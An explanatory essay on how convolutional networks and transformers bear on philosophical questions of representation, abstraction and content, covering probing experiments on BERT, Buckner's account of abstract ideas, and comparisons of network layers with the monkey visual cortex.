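# Deep Convolutional Networks and Transformers in the Philosophy of Mind and Science

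## Neural networks, and what philosophers mean by representation

Deep convolutional networks and transformers are two designs of artificial neural network, a kind of program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The modern era of image recognition began with convolutional networks, and transformers underlie language models such as those in ChatGPT. Both interest philosophers because they bear on old questions about how general ideas come from particular experiences, what makes a physical state be about something, and how much a learner must have built in from the start. Philosophers debated many of these questions in the 1980s and 1990s in relation to much smaller networks. They now disagree about whether the newer designs add anything besides size.

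Much of that disagreement arises because engineers and philosophers use the word "representation" differently. Understanding what either group means requires some idea of what goes on inside a network.

### How a network computes and learns

A network consists of units joined by connections. Each unit outputs a number, its activation, and each connection has a number, its weight. To get its activation, a unit multiplies every incoming activation by the weight on that connection, adds up the products, usually adds a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, the output layer gives the answer, and any layers in between are called hidden layers. The activations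 of one layer, listed in order, form a vector, which one can picture as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units.

A network small enough to work out by hand can compute "exclusive or": output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and otherwise 0. It needs two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

| Inputs x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output y |
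|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network cannot do this task without the hidden layer, a limit that Buckner (2019), in *Deep Learning*, traces to Minsky and Papert's work of 1969. If the four inputs are drawn as the corners of a square, the two that should give 1 are at opposite corners, and no straight line separates them from the other two. The hidden layer maps both of these inputs to the same point, (1, 0), which a straight line can separate from the others.

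A real network's weights are set by training rather than by hand. Suppose the last weight starts at −1 instead of −2. For the input (1, 1), the output is then 2 − 1 = 1, when it should be 0. A loss function turns the error into a single number, here the squared difference, which is 1. The slope of the loss with respect to that weight is 2 × error × h₂ = 2, so raising the weight would increase the loss. Gradient descent therefore lowers the weight slightly. With a step size of 0.1, the weight goes to −1.2, the output falls to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.64. If the other weights stay fixed, ten such steps bring the output down to about 0.11.

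Real training changes all the weights at once. The standard algorithm, backpropagation, finds the slopes for earlier layers by passing the error back through the connections. The weight from x₁ to h₂, for instance, has a slope of 2 × 1 × (−1) × 1 = −2, so training would raise it. Language models learn the same way, with a loss that measures how badly the network predicted the next piece of text. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, but the activations still change with every input.

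The networks of the 1980s and 1990s already worked like this. Buckner describes the typical one as having at most three or four layers between input and output, one kind of unit, and links from every unit to every unit in the next layer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, named after the movement that built these networks, describes some famous examples. NETtalk pronounced written English. Rumelhart and McClelland's network formed past tenses and, like children, went through a phase of errors such as "broked". Elman's predicted the next word in sentences built from a 23-word vocabulary. Philosophers were struck that NETtalk distinguished consonants from vowels by different patterns across all its hidden units, with no single unit for either. They also noticed that damaged networks became somewhat less accurate but kept working, and that the networks' categories had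 better and worse members, much like ordinary concepts. In the most famous objection, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that such networks could not explain why anyone who can think that Ann loves Bob can also think that Bob loves Ann.

### Vehicle, content and format

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe a representation in machine learning as an internal encoding of data that a model can use. The word often covers any activation between input and output, and in that sense h₁ and h₂ above are representations. Philosophers usually also require that the internal state stand for something, that it be able to misrepresent that thing, and that the system use it as standing for that thing. Even philosophers agree only loosely. In *Intro to the Symposium*, which introduces a 2026 collection on the subject, Sprevak and Fallon remark on how little psychologists, neuroscientists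 and AI researchers agree about what the term means.

Three more terms help to keep the questions apart. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that does the representing, such as ink on a page, a firing neuron, or a direction in a network's activation space. The content is what the representation is about, or what it represents as being the case. The format is the way the vehicle encodes the content. A sentence, a map and a thermometer can all carry information about the weather, but they encode it differently. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, cautions that a medium may vary in many ways, and only the variations that the system's operations respond to belong to the format. The liquid in a thermometer has a colour as well as a height, but only the height matters to someone reading the temperature.

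Confusing the engineer's sense of "representation" with the philosopher's can lead to mistakes. In 2024 Huh and colleagues reported that as models grow, they arrange the same inputs in increasingly similar patterns, even when one model processes images and another text. They proposed that the models are converging on the structure of a single reality. Landau and Keren reply that a similar arrangement does not settle what any of the models' internal states are about. They also cite a follow-up by Gröger and colleagues (2026), who found that much of the similarity disappeared after they corrected for chance matches, which are more common in larger models.

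### Flies, bees and functions

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, set out two conditions shared by most theories that try to explain content in scientific terms. The information condition requires that the vehicle reliably carry information about what it represents, as smoke carries information about fire. The use condition requires that this information guide what the system does next, so that changing the vehicle would change the system's behaviour in a way that makes sense given the content.

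These two conditions do not allow for misrepresentation. Suppose flies usually cause a neural state that makes a frog snap, but bees occasionally cause it too. If the state is about whatever causes it, its content is "fly or bee" rather than "fly", and the frog is right about the bee. The use condition does not help, because the frog snaps at both. Every apparent mistake then counts as a correct representation. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. His solution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls asymmetric dependency, was that bees set off the state only because flies do, and not the other way round.

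A more popular answer appeals to function. A pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even when damage prevents it from doing so, because evolution selected pineal glands for secreting it. Teleosemantics is the family of theories that treat content in the same way. Fred Dretske began with "indication", which cannot be mistaken, since a state indicates a fly only if there is a fly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that he then proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, so it can misrepresent when it fails to perform that function. Ruth Millikan looked instead at the mechanisms that use the state, and asked what must be true of the world for them to succeed at what evolution selected them to do. Nicholas Shea allows learning, as well as evolution, to establish functions. On his account,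 internal states represent when they have an exploitable relation to the world, such as correlation, and are part of internal processing that helps perform a task stabilised by selection or learning.

The main objection to such theories, according to PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content*, is that functions are not determinate enough to fix determinate contents. Frogs that snapped at flies also snapped at food and at small dark moving things, so it is unclear which of these evolution selected the frog's internal state for detecting. If it was small dark moving things, the frog represented the bee correctly.

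The other well-known objection is Donald Davidson's Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of a man. The copy walks and talks like the original, but nothing in it has a history of selection, so on the classical theory none of its thoughts is about anything. Many philosophers find this unbelievable. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which this objection was the main thing keeping the author's naturalist colleagues from accepting teleosemantics. Shea accepts part of the conclusion: he thinks Swampman has no settled contents at first, but gains them as he interacts with his surroundings and learns from the results. The objection is weaker for trained networks, since their states do have a history of being shaped by training. The analogue of Swampman would be a network whose randomly generated weights happened to match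 those of a trained one.

### Turning the conditions into tests

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) turns these ideas into three criteria that an experimenter can check. The activations must carry information about a property, the network must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. One such property is grammatical number, singular or plural. To predict "goes" rather than "go" in "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", a model must use the number of "boy" and ignore that of "keys", which is closer to the verb.

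To check for information, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the activations while the network's weights stay fixed. The information that activations h carry about a property Z is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), the uncertainty about Z before one sees h minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss cannot be lower than that remaining uncertainty, so a probe that does well on new sentences shows that the information is there. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues probed BERT, a 12-layer transformer that keeps a vector of 768 numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). Their probe computed the probability that a noun was singular from its vector r as σ(θ·r + b), where θ and b are learned and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At every layer, the probe removed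 nearly all uncertainty about whether the noun was singular or plural.

But a probe may find information that the network never touches. So the next step is an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations. The probe's θ marks a direction in activation space, and Lasri and colleagues subtracted from each vector the part that lay along it:

r′ = r − (θ·r / ‖θ‖²) θ

They then trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe could recover grammatical number. For nouns, this meant removing between 17 and 70 directions, depending on the layer. When they erased number from the subject noun in the early layers, BERT's accuracy in choosing the verb fell by about 0.3. Erasing equally many random directions lowered it by 0.06 at the first stage and had no effect after that.

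The same experiments show that a probe can read information at some point in a network even if the network doesn't use it at that point. By layer 7 a probe could read the grammatical number at the position of the missing verb, but erasing it there made almost no difference until layer 9, presumably because later layers could still get it from other words. Erasing the directions that encode number in *verbs* from the noun's representation did no harm.

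Harding requires that erasing a property change the model's output in the expected way. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children". If erasing number moves each to 50%, that is evidence that the model was using number. If the model switches to "was" instead, the intervention has affected something else. She also requires that the intervention leave other properties unchanged, as measured by probes for those properties. No experimenter can check every property, so she treats her criteria as an ideal that real experiments approach to different degrees. A researcher can also flip the number instead of erasing it, by shifting the activations until probes classify a singular subject as plural. If the network uses this information, it should then give the plural verb the higher probability.

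The test for misrepresentation is whether correcting the representation repairs the mistake. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied a recurrent network, an older kind of language model that reads a sentence word by word. Using probes, they found that when the network chose the wrong verb, it had often already encoded the wrong grammatical number (singular or plural) by the time it had read the subject. They therefore paused the network just after the subject, adjusted its activations to bring the probe's output closer to the right answer, and let it continue. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", the network had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests"; after the adjustment, "suggests" was clearly more probable. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences, but there were only 41 of these, so the gain amounts to three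 sentences. The rise from 70.7% to 75.6% on 369 nonsense variants is stronger evidence.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps criteria similar to Harding's other two but drops the requirement that a representation be able to misrepresent, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves.

A deeper worry is that calling the experiment a repair assumes an answer to the question of content. Giulianelli and colleagues labelled each sentence with the number of its main verb, which in correct English is always the number of the subject too. The state could therefore be about the subject ("this noun is singular") or about what comes next ("expect a verb ending in -s"), and the probe, the erasure and the nudge would give the same results either way. More experiments could help decide between these readings, for instance by checking whether erasing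 the state also disrupts the choice between "it" and "they". But a state that merely passes along a causal influence would respond to all these interventions too, and such a state cannot be *wrong* about anything. Millière and Buckner conclude that the tests cannot distinguish a representation from a mere causal intermediary unless we first have a theory of content that specifies what the state is supposed to track. In Sprevak and Fallon's summary, John Krakauer and William Ramsey make a similar complaint about neuroscience, where they think "causal mediators" would often explain the data just as well.

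Teleosemantics can supply the missing standard. Training rewards correct predictions, and tracking the grammatical roles of words helps a network make them, so training plausibly gave some internal states the function of tracking number. If so, a state that indicates "plural" for a singular subject fails to perform its function, and the nudge is a correction. The indeterminacy in the frog example remains, since a state that carries the subject's number also helps to predict the verb. Grammatical number is also an easy case, because it is a property of the training text. For chairs, board positions and proteins, it takes more argument to establish what training gave a state the function of tracking.

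## How an image classifier learns the general idea of a chair

Empiricists hold that general ideas come from experience, but people experience only particular things. Every triangle anyone has seen had a definite size and definite angles. In 1690 the English philosopher John Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral, isosceles nor scalene, "but all and none of these at once". Later philosophers mocked the passage. In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), Buckner argues that Locke was struggling to express something true, and that deep convolutional networks show how a physical system could form such an idea. These networks apply the same small learned filters at every position of an image. Buckner's main test case is the chair, which is harder than the triangle because no neat definition covers all chairs.

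### Locke's triangle and its critics

In *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), Berkeley first described the process he meant to attack. The mind supposedly notices what Peter, James and John have in common, leaves out what is peculiar to each, and ends up with an idea of man that includes colour and height but no particular colour or height. Berkeley reported that he could not do this. He could picture a hand separated from its body, since a hand can exist that way, but any hand he pictured had a particular shape and colour. He joked that if Locke were right, children could not chat about their sugar-plums and rattles until they had tacked together "numberless inconsistencies".

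Hume agreed in *Of abstract ideas*, a section of his 1739 *Treatise*. He argued that the precise length of a line is not distinct from the line, so the mind cannot drop the length and keep the rest. He proposed that general ideas are particular ideas attached to a word. Someone who hears "triangle" might picture an equilateral one while remaining ready to picture others. If they then say that all triangles have three equal angles, examples of scalene and isosceles triangles "immediately crowd in upon us" and show the mistake. Hume could not explain why the right examples come to mind when they do, and attributed it to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

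Buckner takes one problem from each side of this dispute. Locke's problem is how anyone forms a general idea from examples whose features are inconsistent with one another. Hume's problem is how the mind produces suitable examples of a general idea when it needs them. Buckner thinks a single set of operations can solve both, running forwards for Locke's problem and in reverse for Hume's.

### Convolution, rectification, pooling and depth

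A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. In a fully connected network, each unit in the first hidden layer therefore needs 150,528 weights. If one unit learns to detect an edge in the top left corner, the network must still learn other weights to detect the same edge in the bottom right.

A convolutional layer avoids this duplication. Its small filters each act on one patch of the image at a time. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, and the network uses the same 27 at every position. Buckner cites a textbook calculation in which convolution detects edges roughly 60,000 times more efficiently than full connections would.

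To see how a filter works, suppose a tiny grey picture has three identical rows, 0 0 0 1 1 1, so that it is dark on the left and bright on the right. The filter also has three identical rows, (−1, 0, 1), and fits into the picture at four positions. At each position, the network multiplies the nine pixels under the filter, called a patch, by the nine weights and adds up the results. This subtracts the sum of the patch's left column from the sum of its right column. Where each row of the patch is 0 0 1, the response is 3 × (1 − 0) = 3. Where the patch is all dark or all bright, the response is 0.

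| Each row of the picture | Filter responses | After rectification | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 1 1 1 | 0, 3, 3, 0 | 0, 3, 3, 0 | 3 |
| 0 0 0 0 1 1 | 0, 0, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 3, 3 | 3 |
| 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 0, −3, −3, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

In the second picture the edge is one pixel further right, and the responses move with it. The third picture goes from bright to dark, so its responses are negative.

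The next step, rectification, applies ReLU to remove the negative responses, so the network passes on a signal only where the filter has found its feature. Without a non-linear step like this, extra layers would add nothing, because two convolutions in a row are equivalent to one larger convolution. ReLU also made deep networks easier to train. The S-shaped functions in older networks have a slope of at most a quarter, so passing an error back through ten of them shrinks it to less than a millionth, ignoring the effect of the weights. ReLU's slope is always 0 or 1, so it either blocks the error or passes it back unchanged.

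Pooling summarises neighbouring responses. The most common version, max-pooling, keeps only the largest. The maximum over all four positions is 3 for both the first and the second picture, so a later unit receiving this number responds to the edge wherever it lies. Real networks usually pool over much smaller areas, so their tolerance for position builds up over several layers. If the network in the example pooled the four responses in pairs, the first picture would give 3, 3 and the second 0, 3, and the difference in position would partly remain. A second round of pooling would remove what was left.

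Depth also lets a network build complex features out of simple ones. Filters in the first layer can respond to edges. Filters in the second layer act on the first layer's output, so they can respond to corners, and later filters can respond to shapes and parts of objects. The last layer is usually fully connected and assigns the label. The visual cortex of mammals inspired this design.

To handle rotation, a network needs filters for several orientations and some way of treating their responses alike, because pooling over positions does not help. Buckner describes max-pooling as also treating these responses alike, by passing on the strongest response among different filters. Most networks, however, pool each filter's responses separately and combine them only in later layers. They therefore have to learn most of their tolerance for rotation in training, whereas their tolerance for position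 is largely built in.

### Untangling the categories

Photographs of the same chair from the front and from behind may have little in common pixel by pixel. Buckner points out that a cat seen from the front can look more like a dog seen from the front than like the same cat seen from behind. Engineers use the term "nuisance variation" for differences that do not change a thing's category, such as position, size and viewing angle in vision, or pitch and duration in hearing.

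An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The images of chairs form a region of this space, known as a manifold, and so do the images of tables. Nuisance variation stretches and bends these regions until they are tangled together. The neuroscientist James DiCarlo and his colleagues compare them to sheets of paper "crumpled into a ball". No flat boundary can separate the chairs from the tables in this state. Each layer of the network moves the points, and training adjusts the weights so that images with the same label end up closer together and images with different labels further apart. By the last layer, a flat boundary can separate them. The exclusive-or network did the same on a small scale when its hidden layer moved two opposite corners of a square to the same point.

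Buckner calls this process transformational abstraction. Some combination of stretching, rotating and shearing will turn any triangle into any other. But he stresses that a mind only has to make triangles look more similar to one another than to squares, not identical.

On this view, the general idea of a triangle is a region in the transformed space. The region contains points for equilateral, isosceles and scalene triangles but is not a picture of any of them, so in this sense it is "all and none" of them. Berkeley and Hume were right that nobody can form a mental image with inconsistent properties, but their objection does not refute Locke if general ideas are not images and cannot be introspected. Buckner compares such a region to Picasso's *L'Aficionado* of 1912, a jumble of bullfighting motifs that resembles no particular spectator but still conveys its subject.

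He also defines one way of encoding things as more abstract than another, relative to a range of classification tasks, if it tolerates more of the nuisance variation that makes those tasks hard. Abstraction is then a matter of degree, which suits chairs, since they resemble one another in overlapping ways without all sharing any one feature. It also depends on the task. In the example above, the pooled number 3 is more abstract than the four separate responses if the task is to say whether there is an edge. The pooled number is useless for saying where the edge is, because position is then no longer a nuisance.

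Buckner notes that logical validity fits the definition as an extreme case, because a valid argument stays valid however one permutes the things it is about. He leaves open whether a convolutional network could learn to recognise validity, and suspects that it would need extra components. Convolutional networks also have limits in vision. According to *Deep Learning*, they are especially efficient only with variation that has a "group-like" structure, meaning changes such as shifts that one can combine and undo. They have no such advantage when the lighting changes or a table hides half the chair.

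In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that no AI vision program could find arbitrary chairs in arbitrary images, and he called the abstraction this takes "the essence of intelligence". Buckner's evidence is that by 2018 several convolutional networks could label the chairs in PASCAL VOC 2012 with 50–70% accuracy. This standard test had 11,530 images for training and validation and 20 kinds of object, of which chairs were the hardest. The networks had no definition of a chair, but they learned from photographs in which people had already labelled the chairs, so they learned to recognise a category that people had chosen. Their accuracy alone does not show that they recognised chairs by shape, because chairs in photographs often stand next to tables, and the networks could have used the tables as a cue.

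The other piece of evidence was AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It combined a search through possible moves with convolutional networks that suggested moves and evaluated positions. Even without the search, its move-suggesting network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong program that simulated more than 100,000 games per turn. Go players describe patterns in terms of "influence" and "stability", and a pattern usually keeps these properties when it is rotated or shifted slightly. AlphaGo received the board in symbolic form, so Buckner concludes that this kind of abstraction also works outside perception.

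### From the idea back to an example

To solve Hume's problem, Buckner proposes running the transformations in reverse, from a point in the chair region back to a picture of a chair at a particular angle and position. This may seem impossible, because the network should have discarded those details. For example, nobody could tell from the pooled value 3 alone which of the first two pictures it came from.

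Buckner answers with a 2016 finding by Hong and colleagues, who reported that the deepest layers of networks trained to recognise objects hold the *most* accessible information about nuisance properties, such as a chair's position. No layer can hold more information about the chair's position than the image does, since the image is the layer's only source, but a simple probe can read that information more easily from deeper layers. Presumably it is easier to determine how a chair is turned once the network has picked out the chair.

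This finding helps Buckner with Hume's problem but complicates his answer to Locke's. Empiricists had never explained how irrelevant details are "left out", and Buckner credits max-pooling with doing this. If those details are easier to read from the deepest layers than from the image, the network has rearranged them more than it has left them out, so that they no longer interfere with sorting chairs from tables. His graded definition still holds, because it requires tolerance of the details, not their removal.

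Actually reversing the layers is harder than the proposal makes it sound. Buckner admits that pooling discards some information and that naive attempts to undo the layers produce checkerboard patterns in the image. Engineers get around this by adding assumptions about images, such as that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar contrast, or by training additional layers to generate pictures. In 2015, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a generative network to draw chairs from many angles, including chairs halfway between two existing designs. In the DeepArt project, Gatys and colleagues redrew a photograph of a row of buildings in the style of Van Gogh, using the activations of a network trained only to classify objects.

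DeepArt is better evidence than a separately trained generator that a classifier's own layers contain what is needed to make examples. A separate generator shows that a network can produce an example from a general idea, but not that it does so by reversing the classifier's steps. Buckner relies on separate generators in *The Debate over Deep Learning Needs More Imagination* (2022), mainly the generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones. Such networks can produce photorealistic images of people who do not exist, and moving along one direction in their activation space can rotate an object through angles that were absent from the training images.

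### Whether the difference is only efficiency

Buckner claims that this is a "qualitatively distinct" form of processing, not just what the networks of the 1980s did with more computing power added. The universal approximation theorem seems to count against him. Cybenko and Hornik proved around 1990 that a network with a single hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. So an older network could in principle imitate any convolutional one.

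Buckner accepts the theorem and replies that it only guarantees that suitable weights exist. Training may never find them, and the network may have to be absurdly large. A small calculation shows how large. Two hidden units can compute

f(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. Feeding the output into another copy of the same layer gives a graph with two peaks, and each further copy doubles the number. Ten layers, with 20 hidden units between them, produce 512 peaks made up of 1,024 straight pieces. In a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, each unit adds at most one bend to the graph, so the same function takes at least 1,023 units. *Deep Learning* describes a general result of this kind by Montúfar and colleagues, and answers those who scoff at "mere efficiency gains" by pointing out that such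 gains would be decisive for animals competing with limited time and resources.

Convolution also changes what a network learns from the same examples, which is a better reply than efficiency. A convolutional network that has seen edges only on the left also recognises them on the right, but nothing in those examples teaches a fully connected network to do so. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) notes that both supporters and critics of neural networks commonly assumed that the networks could generalise only between items that share features. In its experiments, convolutional networks succeeded on test items that shared no features with the training items. The theorem does not bear on this, because it concerns which functions a network could compute, not which one it will learn from a limited set of examples. The convolutional networks succeeded partly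 because engineers built in the assumption that position does not matter. Transformers that classify images start with fewer such assumptions.

The case for max-pooling is weaker. Springenberg and colleagues reported in 2014 that networks could be just as accurate using convolutions that skip some positions instead. AlphaGo's move-suggesting network had no pooling layers either, which is awkward for Buckner because he emphasizes AlphaGo so much. The DeepArt researchers got better pictures by averaging than by taking the maximum.

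In a footnote Buckner replies that max-pooling is perhaps only one member of a family of techniques, and that any biologically relevant network must combine the responses of nearby detectors somehow. The arithmetic supports him up to a point. Since

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a),

ordinary layers can compute a maximum without any special pooling unit. But a network that *can* take a maximum need not do so. If many different operations produce the same tolerance, the philosophical weight has to rest on the gradual untangling of categories, and max-pooling becomes one way among several of helping it along.

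### The charge of regress

Lopes (2023), in *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, agrees with Buckner that convolutional networks do what the empiricists described, but thinks this is what is wrong with them. The argument comes from Edmund Husserl, who used it against empiricist theories of abstraction. A red triangle resembles a red square in one respect and a green triangle in another, and having the idea of red requires telling these respects apart. A system that works only with similarity can specify the first respect only by pointing to other things that are similar in the same way, and it can specify that similarity only by pointing to still more things. The regress stops only if the system already has the idea of red, which makes the explanation circular. Jerry Fodor similarly argued that the notion of similar content presupposes the notion of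 identical content.

Lopes thinks identity matters because we use concepts in logic. "All chairs are furniture" and "this is a chair" together imply that this is furniture, but only if "chair" means the same thing both times. Borrowing a phrase from W. V. Quine, Lopes says that networks represent "half-entities", blends of similar cases that one cannot count or identify as the same thing again. Lopes proposes a hybrid in which a network learns what is chair-like and, once it gets close enough, triggers a separate symbol, CHAIR, in a language of thought, an inner code with a sentence-like structure.

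Buckner had already set part of this aside in 2018, when he wrote that he was trying to explain only an individual's category representations, not concepts in the sense that requires objective standards of correctness and agreement between people. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) also observes that Buckner does not claim networks learn human concepts. Lopes accepts that researchers with such modest aims can ignore the argument, and directs it at those who say networks acquire concepts in the full sense.

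The regress is less convincing as an argument about categories. The network's weights fix each respect of similarity, so the network does not have to specify it through further similarities, as the regress assumes. The filter with rows (−1, 0, 1) performs the same subtraction on every picture without needing to compare the result with earlier pictures. Hume also denied the premise that similarity always presupposes identity in some respect. In a footnote he remarked that blue is more like green than like scarlet, although all three are simple and the likeness is not a separate ingredient that blue and green share. Lopes could answer that the weights explain which things the network groups together, but not what it represents them *as*. That is true, but it is the general problem of content, and Buckner can appeal here, as he can for grammatical number, to what training selected the weights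 for.

The point about logic is stronger, because a classifier that labels two photographs "chair" cannot express that they show the same chair, or that every chair in the room is broken. Buckner can accept this, since he presents abstraction as one of several components of intelligence.

### Why "bell" leads to "food"

Buckner extended the argument in a later book, *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, which pairs recent networks with empiricist accounts of memory, imagination, attention and empathy. He argues that the mind starts with general-purpose faculties like these but no innate ideas. Rushing and Herrmann, in their *Review of Cameron J. Buckner's From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2025), find the case that machine learning can inform the philosophy of mind compelling, but they complain that Buckner never states his proposal precisely enough to derive testable predictions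 from it.

Imagination is supposed to solve Hume's problem, but Weiskopf, in *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), thinks Buckner has answered the wrong question. Fodor had asked how an empiricist can explain association. If someone has learned to associate bells with food, the thought of a bell must somehow bring on the thought of food. Inspecting the thought of a bell will not reveal this, because it contains no record of past pairings. A generative network can go from the general idea of a bell to a picture of a particular bell, which may well be a kind of imagination, but this does not help explain how the thought of a bell leads to the thought of food.

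The objection seems right about generative adversarial networks, but it does not apply to neural networks in general. A network can store the history of past pairings in its connections rather than in the thought of a bell itself, and if trained on enough pairings it will produce "food" when given "bell". Weiskopf acknowledges in a note that Fodor himself described a connectionist solution to this problem and distinguished Hume's picture of the mind from nearly all modern ones. If Weiskopf is right, Buckner chose the wrong kind of network to solve the problem.

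Hume's triangles raise a similar difficulty even though they involve no association between different things. His reasoner needs an example that refutes a given claim. A network that drew triangles at random would quickly refute the claim that a triangle's angles are all equal, because almost every triangle is a counterexample. But it might never draw the isosceles triangle needed to refute the claim that no triangle has two equal sides. A system has to use the claim to decide what to draw if it is to find the right example.

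## Convolutional networks compared with the monkey visual cortex

Buckner's argument shows at most that a physical system could form general ideas by transforming images in stages. Neuroscientists have tried to find out whether brains do it this way by comparing the activations in convolutional networks with the firing of neurons in monkeys. They concentrate on the ventral stream, a series of areas in the visual cortex that monkeys and humans use to recognise objects. Signals pass from V1, where many neurons respond to edges, through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). A simple classifier can use the firing of a sample of IT neurons to identify what kind of object the animal is looking at, even when the object's size, position and angle vary a lot.

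By the early 2010s neuroscientists could predict the responses of V1 neurons fairly well, but not those of neurons in V4 or IT. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) looked for networks that were good at recognising objects, and only afterwards checked whether the networks' activations resembled the neurons' responses.

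### Thousands of networks and 296 recording sites

The researchers made 5,760 images by placing 3D models of objects from eight categories, including chairs, faces and boats, in front of natural scenes. They chose each background at random, so it gave no clue to the object. Two macaques saw each image for a tenth of a second while implanted electrodes recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. Each site's response was its average firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared.

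The team then generated thousands of small convolutional networks with one to three layers. Each had 57 settings, such as the number of layers and the type of pooling, and random filter weights. Among networks with randomly chosen settings, the correlation between accuracy at recognising objects and fit to IT was 0.55. When a search procedure chose the settings for accuracy, without using neural data, the correlation rose to 0.78. The most accurate of these networks fitted IT as well as networks the researchers had selected for that fit.

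Following this trend, they built a larger network with four layers and selected it for accuracy on different objects and backgrounds. It recognised the test objects about as accurately as a classifier reading the IT neurons did. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance at a typical IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Its third layer explained 51.7% at a typical V4 site, more than the top or bottom layer did.

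Yamins and colleagues tested whether the network fits IT only because both sort objects into the same categories. They compared the network with an "ideal observer", a hypothetical model whose only information is the category of every object. The ideal observer predicted IT less well than the network did, and V4 hardly at all.

### What a regression score measures

These percentages come from linear regression. For each site, the researchers found the weighted sum of a layer's activations that best matched the site's firing on some of the images, then used the same weights to predict its firing on the others. The procedure is like a probe, but it predicts a neuron's firing rate instead of a property such as grammatical number. The score is the squared correlation between predicted and actual firing, corrected for the slight variation in a neuron's response when the same image is shown repeatedly.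 If the squared correlation is 0.4 and 80% of the variation in firing is repeatable, the score is 0.4/0.8, or 50%.

Suppose a neuron fires only when exactly one of two lights is on, as in the exclusive-or problem. A regression from the two inputs scores zero, because neither input correlates with the neuron's firing. A regression from the hidden layer of the small network described earlier scores 100%, because the neuron's firing equals h₁ − 2h₂. So if a deep layer scores high and the pixels score badly, this shows that the network has transformed the pixels non-linearly in a way that makes the neuron's response easy to predict.

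Predicting a neuron's firing from a network unit's activation doesn't show that the two respond to the same thing. For example, the neuron might respond to round objects and the unit to red ones. A regression on their responses to some photographs of fruit could give the rule firing = 10 + 10 × activation. The table shows this rule applied to new photographs.

| New photograph | Unit's activation | Predicted firing | Actual firing |
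|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow banana | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| Pear with a red blush | 1 | 20 | 18 |
| Red cherry | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| Yellow cherry | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Red banana | 2 | 30 | 10 |

On the first three photographs the squared correlation is 0.96, but the last two show that the unit was responding to colour. Testing on new images detects a regression that has memorised the old ones, but it can't separate the effects of shape and colour if the two are correlated in both sets.

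### Mapping a model onto a mechanism

In 2011 the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed a stricter standard for explanation in neuroscience. Under this standard, a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to the parts, activities and organisation of the mechanism that produces it, and the dependencies among them correspond to causal relations among those parts. A digital clock fails as a model of a mechanical clock because nothing inside it corresponds to the gears, even though it predicts the mechanical clock's time perfectly.

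Convolutional networks seem to fail as well, because their units don't produce spikes and don't match particular neurons. In the two-part paper *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) reply that neuroscientists already ignore details like these when they compare two animals. A neuron in one monkey's IT has no exact counterpart in another monkey's IT, so neuroscientists usually predict its response from a weighted sum of the responses of the second monkey's neurons. Yamins and colleagues used the same method on the network. Cao and Yamins argue that if this is good enough to say that two monkeys share a mechanism, it should be good enough for a network and a monkey.

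They also require that a model be "runnable", meaning able to perform the task on new images. These two requirements exclude some models that predict well. Other researchers trained a seven-layer network to reproduce the input and output of a single cortical neuron. The network was accurate, but its seven layers correspond to nothing in the cell. A huge network with one hidden layer would also fail as a model of the ventral stream, even if it computed the right function, because its one hidden layer could not correspond to the stream's sequence of areas.

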